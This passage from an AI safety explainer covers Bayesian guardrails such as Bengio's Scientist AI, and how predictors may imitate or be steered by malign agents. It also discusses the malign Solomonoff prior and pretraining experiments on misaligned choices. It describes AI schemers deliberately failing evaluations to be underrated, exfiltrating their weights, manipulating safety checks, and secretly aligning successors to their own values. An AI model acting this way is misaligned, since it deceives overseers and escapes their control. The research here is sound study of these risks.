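An average can also hide one theory's high risk estimate among many low ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the member who correctly predicts harm. Always adopting the most pessimistic member's estimate avoids this, because that estimate can't be lower than the right member's.

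The rule first removes the least probable theories. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories.

The risk estimate can depend entirely on where the designers set the cut-off fraction. Suppose you think there is a 2.7% probability that the AI is a schemer, and a proposed action has a 50% chance of causing harm if it is a schemer and a 0.1% chance if it is benign. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 1.4%. A cut-off of 1% keeps the schemer theory and gives an estimate of 50%, while a cut-off of 5% drops that theory and gives an estimate of 0.1%.

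Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the cut-off is low enough, the estimate will probably never be below the true risk. For 99% confidence, the cut-off must be less than a hundredth of the true theory's prior probability. If that prior was one in a million, the cut-off must be below one in a hundred million, which may mean keeping many far-fetched theories.

They tested the rule in a simulated game of up to 25 turns, in which a player repeatedly picks one of ten options without knowing which features earn rewards. A reward above a certain size causes an explosion and ends the game. This imitates situations where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, a very low cut-off made the guardrail reject almost everything, which meant few explosions but also little reward. A cut-off close to 1 let most actions through and led to frequent explosions. At that cut-off,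 the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. With cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One such theory is that the AI is a perfect schemer. Checks that find nothing wrong never count against this theory, so the rule may never drop it. If a theory predicts that an unstoppable AI will cause harm whatever happens, this guardrail will block every action for as long as the theory stays on the list.

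### Known limits and past forecasts

Known limits on an agent's resources can make the forecast depend on people's actions again. Suppose an AI's parameters take up 2 terabytes, and its only outside connection carries 1 megabyte a second. Sending out a complete copy of itself would take 23 days. If people give it ten minutes of access, it can send 0.03% of a copy, however intelligent it is. With this limit in the model, the estimated risk is far higher for a month of access than for ten minutes. If the model instead assumed that the AI was certain to succeed, the two estimates would be the same.

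The estimate should also include some probability that the limit fails, since the AI might find a faster connection or a way to make a useful copy much smaller. If you give the AI a 2% chance of getting around the limit and are certain it would then escape, your estimate of the risk from ten minutes of access is 2%.

A limit on the number of attempts is less informative. An agent that can only try options blindly gets about 10 bits of optimization power from a thousand attempts, because it keeps the best of a thousand random results. But somebody who knows the code to a four-digit lock gets 13.3 bits from a single attempt. Any cap on an agent's power therefore has to account for what the agent knows as well as how many times it can try.

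Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can show whether a model overestimates or underestimates an agent's power. Suppose the model's estimate was a 95% chance that an AI would finish each of 20 projects, and it finished 12. That result would be about 68,000 times as probable if the chance had been 60%. The estimate for similar projects should therefore be lower, unless there was a very strong reason for the original figure.

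Scores of this kind are least informative about the forecasts that matter most. Nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a theory that an AI will turn on people at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong. You can partly get round this by using the model to make forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as how often the AI will recognise a hidden test or how much money it could raise in a week. But an AI that wants people to underrate it could fail on purpose. You would then underestimate its power, and the model's past forecasts would still score well.

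## Can a modelled agent influence the predictor's answers?

An AI that fails on purpose lowers people's estimates of its ability by changing the evidence they see. An agent may also influence a predictor's answers just by being part of the predictor's world model. How much influence it has this way depends partly on what you ask the predictor.

### Forecasts and imitations

Suppose a predictor's world model includes an AI that wants to break into a company's network. If you ask how likely the AI is to succeed, the predictor might answer 0.3, which is a forecast about the agent. If you ask what the AI would write to the company's security staff, the predictor imitates the agent and writes an email. If that email is persuasive, it can fool the staff even though the predictor wrote it and not the AI.

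Language models learn to continue text, so by default they imitate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects its training text from the internet. The model uses a prompt as evidence to infer what kind of world would probably contain that text, then predicts what comes next. Because the evidence is only text, a prompt can request a document that looks like the solution to a problem, but can't ensure that it is one.

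Asking for unusually good work can lead the predictor to expect an AI author, which may be malign. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. Suppose you ask for a complete solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend, dated a year from now. The predictor might initially assign a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish one by then, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that a malign AI will publish something that looks like one. Given a prompt that presents the document as real, the malign AI is five times as likely as people to be its author. The answer you get may then be the predictor's best guess at what such an AI would write to manipulate its readers. Asking for a document dated today may not help, since a full solution would be even less likely to appear now.

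Hubinger and colleagues saw a harmless hint of this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model wrote an article on the future of AI and then gave the author as "an AI writer", but it wrote "Sophia" when the author line came before the article. In the first case, it may have inferred from its own text that an AI had written it, though its training as an assistant may also have biased it towards saying so.

A predictor that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to trust that person's work, even with only human abilities behind it, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could pose an existential risk. The predictor could imitate a malign superintelligence even if none appears in its training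 text, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing and can roughly predict what it would try to do.

A predictor will rarely imitate a malign AI if such AIs are unlikely to exist, but if they are likely, its cleverest answers may come from imitating them. Imitation is therefore least safe when malign AIs are likely, which is also when people most need it to be safe. Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose wording prompts so that the predictor imitates people working without AI.

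Later work has extended the idea to chatbots. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed the same year. In this model, a language model learns many characters from its training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, a chatbot is playing a character even when it answers as itself.

### What changes if the model is coarse?

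A goal-based model of the malign AI doesn't include a plan. The predictor can still make a forecast without one, but to write the AI's email it has to search for words that would serve the AI's goal. The email can therefore be no more cunning than the predictor can make it, just as the novice playing in Kasparov's place could find only a novice's move.

Coarseness limits the skill of an imitation without changing its aim. The limit matters less when people use many outputs. Suppose a superintelligence could hide a flaw in a program that reviewers would miss 90% of the time, and a weaker predictor imitating it could hide one that they would miss 5% of the time. If the predictor hides a flaw in each of a hundred programs, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that they will miss at least one.

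The limit also matters less if the predictor is very capable. Scientist AI's guardrail is supposed to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so its own search might find equally good plans. A predictor that answered by running a copy of the agent would return the agent's own plan, whatever the predictor's ability.

A forecast reveals much less than an imitation, but people can combine many forecasts. If a predictor can correctly answer yes-or-no questions about a four-digit lock code, you can find the code with 14 of them, starting with whether it is above 4999. To show that their design loses none of a language model's abilities, Bengio and colleagues note that you could recover ordinary next-word prediction from their Predictor by asking how likely a text is to continue with each possible word. But someone who asked these questions about a text by a malign AI, one word after another,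 would be using the Predictor to imitate that AI.

Safety therefore depends on the question as well as the predictor. If you ask Scientist AI whether a proposed security measure would stop an AI from escaping, it should give its own estimate. If you ask what that AI would say about the measure, it should predict the AI's answer, including any lies.

### Agents inside an explanation of the data

In these cases, someone has to ask the predictor for the agent's words. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that agents could also shape the answers to ordinary questions, because the simplest explanations of a predictor's data may contain agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates and extends the argument.

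It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. As with Scientist AI's theories, each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, a weighting known as the Solomonoff prior. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A very short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules.
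2. If such a universe runs for long enough, it may give rise to agents with goals, who gradually take control of more of it.
3. The program also has to specify which part of the universe to read as its output, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals.
4. The agents can work out that their universe is simple, and therefore that its output influences predictors elsewhere. If they control the output, they can make it match a predictor's data until an important moment, then change it to suit their goals.

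An honest program would describe our physics, then pick out the predictor's camera from everything else in the universe. Picking out the camera may take many bits, because nothing in physics marks it as special. The agents can look for cameras whose data somebody will use to make an important decision, so their program may need fewer bits to pick out the same camera.

Suppose that describing our physics takes 1,000 bits and pointing to the camera takes another 300. Describing the agents' universe also takes 1,000 bits, specifying its output channel takes 50, and singling out our camera from the agents' other targets takes 150. The agents' program is 100 bits shorter, which makes it 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable. If singling out our camera took 350 bits instead, the program that describes our physics would be more probable by the same factor. Nobody knows the real lengths, and critics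 dispute that programs with scheming agents would make up most of the prior.

The human brain, the only general intelligence known to have evolved, looks very complicated, but the program only has to describe laws under which a brain could evolve. A stronger objection is that no real predictor would have enough computing power to run a universe until it produced a civilisation. The ideal predictor has unlimited computing power, but you might hope to keep such agents out by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

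*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this would work. Its example is the hypothesis that Earth is in a zoo run by aliens. A predictor could use this hypothesis by reasoning in the abstract about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo, without simulating the aliens' universe. Such reasoning can be short and quick, so a goal-based model of the zookeepers could avoid much of the computation that was supposed to rule them out.

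### Does a penalty on length keep them out?

Scientist AI's designers replied in 2025 that a theory that includes an agent with a hidden agenda faces two penalties. Describing the agent and its goals takes extra bits, and 10 extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Elaborate scheming would probably take many more. Scheming also uses computation. If a predictor with limited computing power uses some of it to plan a takeover, it has less left for making accurate predictions, so the theory will fit the data less well. The designers added that the threat needed more research.

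Both penalties are severe for a theory that describes a scheme in detail, but much milder for the theory that a capable agent wants X. The data already contain companies, governments and AIs, so the world model needs a general description of capable agents anyway. A theory that gives one of them a hidden goal only has to specify the agent and the goal. Picking one goal from a list of 1,000 equally simple ones takes about 10 bits. Ten independent events that are each twice as probable if the agent has the goal would offset those bits, because together they raise the odds by a factor of 1,024.

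The penalty also applies to each theory separately. If 200 theories each need 10 extra bits to describe a different hidden goal, and all fit the data as well as the ordinary theory, together they have about a fifth of its weight. Their predictions might differ and partly cancel out, but they might also all predict that the agent will seek money or avoid being switched off.

The computing penalty is also smaller for a theory that doesn't include a plan, because there is none to work out. For the same reason, such a theory often can't corrupt an answer very effectively. Suppose the theory is that a hidden agent controls what the predictor will observe. To answer a question about chemistry, the predictor would have to work out which false result would best serve that agent, which could be very hard. But if the question is whether people will notice any harm from an action, the agent's preferred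 answer is probably "no", and finding it takes almost no computation. The penalties are therefore a better defence against an elaborate scheme than against a simple one aimed at a safety check.

### Modelling a malicious agent without being one

Bengio and colleagues gave another reply in 2026, extending their argument that a system can predict agents without being one. A posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but updating on data gives it no preference about the effects of its answers. The researchers expect that if a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the system for its explanations.

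This is a good reply to the worry that a predictor will adopt the goals of the agents it describes. It is less effective against Christiano's argument, because his ideal predictor has no goals either. It averages the predictions of its theories, and the agents cause harm by choosing what some of those theories predict.

The reply also assumes that nobody has selected the training data to steer the predictor. An AI that knew people were recording its behaviour could try to steer the predictor by behaving well while being recorded. Bengio and colleagues exclude such deliberate manipulation from their analysis.

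### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might also produce a predictor that departs from the posterior in a harmful way. The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers would together add more risk than the system-wide threshold allows. Its main theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior's. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 50, the chance of getting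 a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 20,000. This bound holds because the overall chance is a weighted average of the chances in each band, none of which can exceed R<sub>shell</sub> times C<sub>bad</sub>.

How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on how small the two factors are, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C<sub>bad</sub> to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. To make this precise, they imagine swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equivalent and relabelling the predictors to match. Training should treat the relabelled predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A process that favoured predictors for bringing about one of those futures would fail this test.

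They expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be small because serious harm would require many errors that all point the same way. Researchers could disprove this by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it.

### Ten thousand errors from one belief

Bengio and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate errors to illustrate how rare such a pattern might be. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) first did this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, someone playing at random has a 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>-200</sup>, chance of winning. The same calculation gives the figure of 10<sup>-20,000</sup> for 10,000 mistakes by the mental-health chatbot's guardrail. The theorem doesn't rely on this calculation.

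A single misconception could produce all of those mistakes, just as one skill produces all of a strong Go player's good moves. For example, the guardrail might wrongly model the chatbot as having the goal of helping its users recover. Each harmful message would then look like well-meant advice, so the guardrail would probably misjudge all of them.

Suppose that one predictor in a million has this belief, and that for those predictors the 10,000 errors are very probable and otherwise independent.

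| How the errors arise | Fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently, with a 1% chance of each | 10<sup>-20,000</sup> |
| From the belief, which makes each error 99.9% likely | 4.5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| From the belief, which makes each error 99.99% likely | 3.7 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |

These fractions are still small, but they depend mainly on how common the belief is, and you can infer almost nothing about that from the number of errors. The theorem remains true, because R<sub>shell</sub> includes predictors that go wrong systematically. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors may be much more common if the errors that cause harm hardly affect the loss. A mistaken belief about one agent could easily cause such errors, since it leaves the answers to nearly all other questions unchanged.

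Goal-based models make shared errors more likely, because the predictor answers every question about an agent from the same few assumptions about its goals and abilities. Training could also favour a mistaken belief without rewarding harm. If the data include only the chatbot's best behaviour, "it wants its users to recover" is a simple theory that fits them well.

The bound gives no protection if the ideal posterior contains the same mistaken belief. The theorem measures danger using the posterior's estimates of harm, so a predictor with the same mistake incurs no loss for it, and harm omitted from both doesn't count towards the predictor's measured danger. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

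### Predictions that help bring themselves about

A forecast can also change the outcome it is about. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a released forecast q to remain correct once people have reacted to it:

q = P(event | do(release q)).

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because a forecast that high makes customers rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate once published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit rules outside the Predictor. These rules could favour the less harmful forecast.

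There may also be no consistent forecast. Suppose the risk is 60% unless a forecast of 50% or more prompts a rescue, which cuts it to 10%. Any forecast would then be wrong once people had seen it. The system would release the one closest to the resulting risk, which here is just under 50%.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a language model thinks it is predicting its own output. Anything it writes is then a correct prediction, so you can't say much about what it will write.

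Predictions about AI may also come true more slowly, through training text. People write that AIs will deceive them and seek power. Later models learn from that text what to expect of an AI, and may behave that way when they play the part of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which differed mainly in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

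The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The invented documents described situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

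| What the model read about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the models worse, because removing most of it reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as gloomy predictions. Extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on situations they didn't cover. Good examples had by far the largest effect, even though the model trained on them was also trained on all the ordinary text.

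Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction would be expected to make it do worse. But adding the bad examples only towards the end of the original training could cause lasting harm. These were small models choosing between two written options, so the results may not carry over to capable agents doing real work.

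Later training on very few examples can also override this kind of influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter, even when another ship would be more profitable. They then showed it 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

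In a second version, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. But both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. Predicting their choices from the goal they stated would have been right 90% of the time for the first version and 13% of the time for the second.
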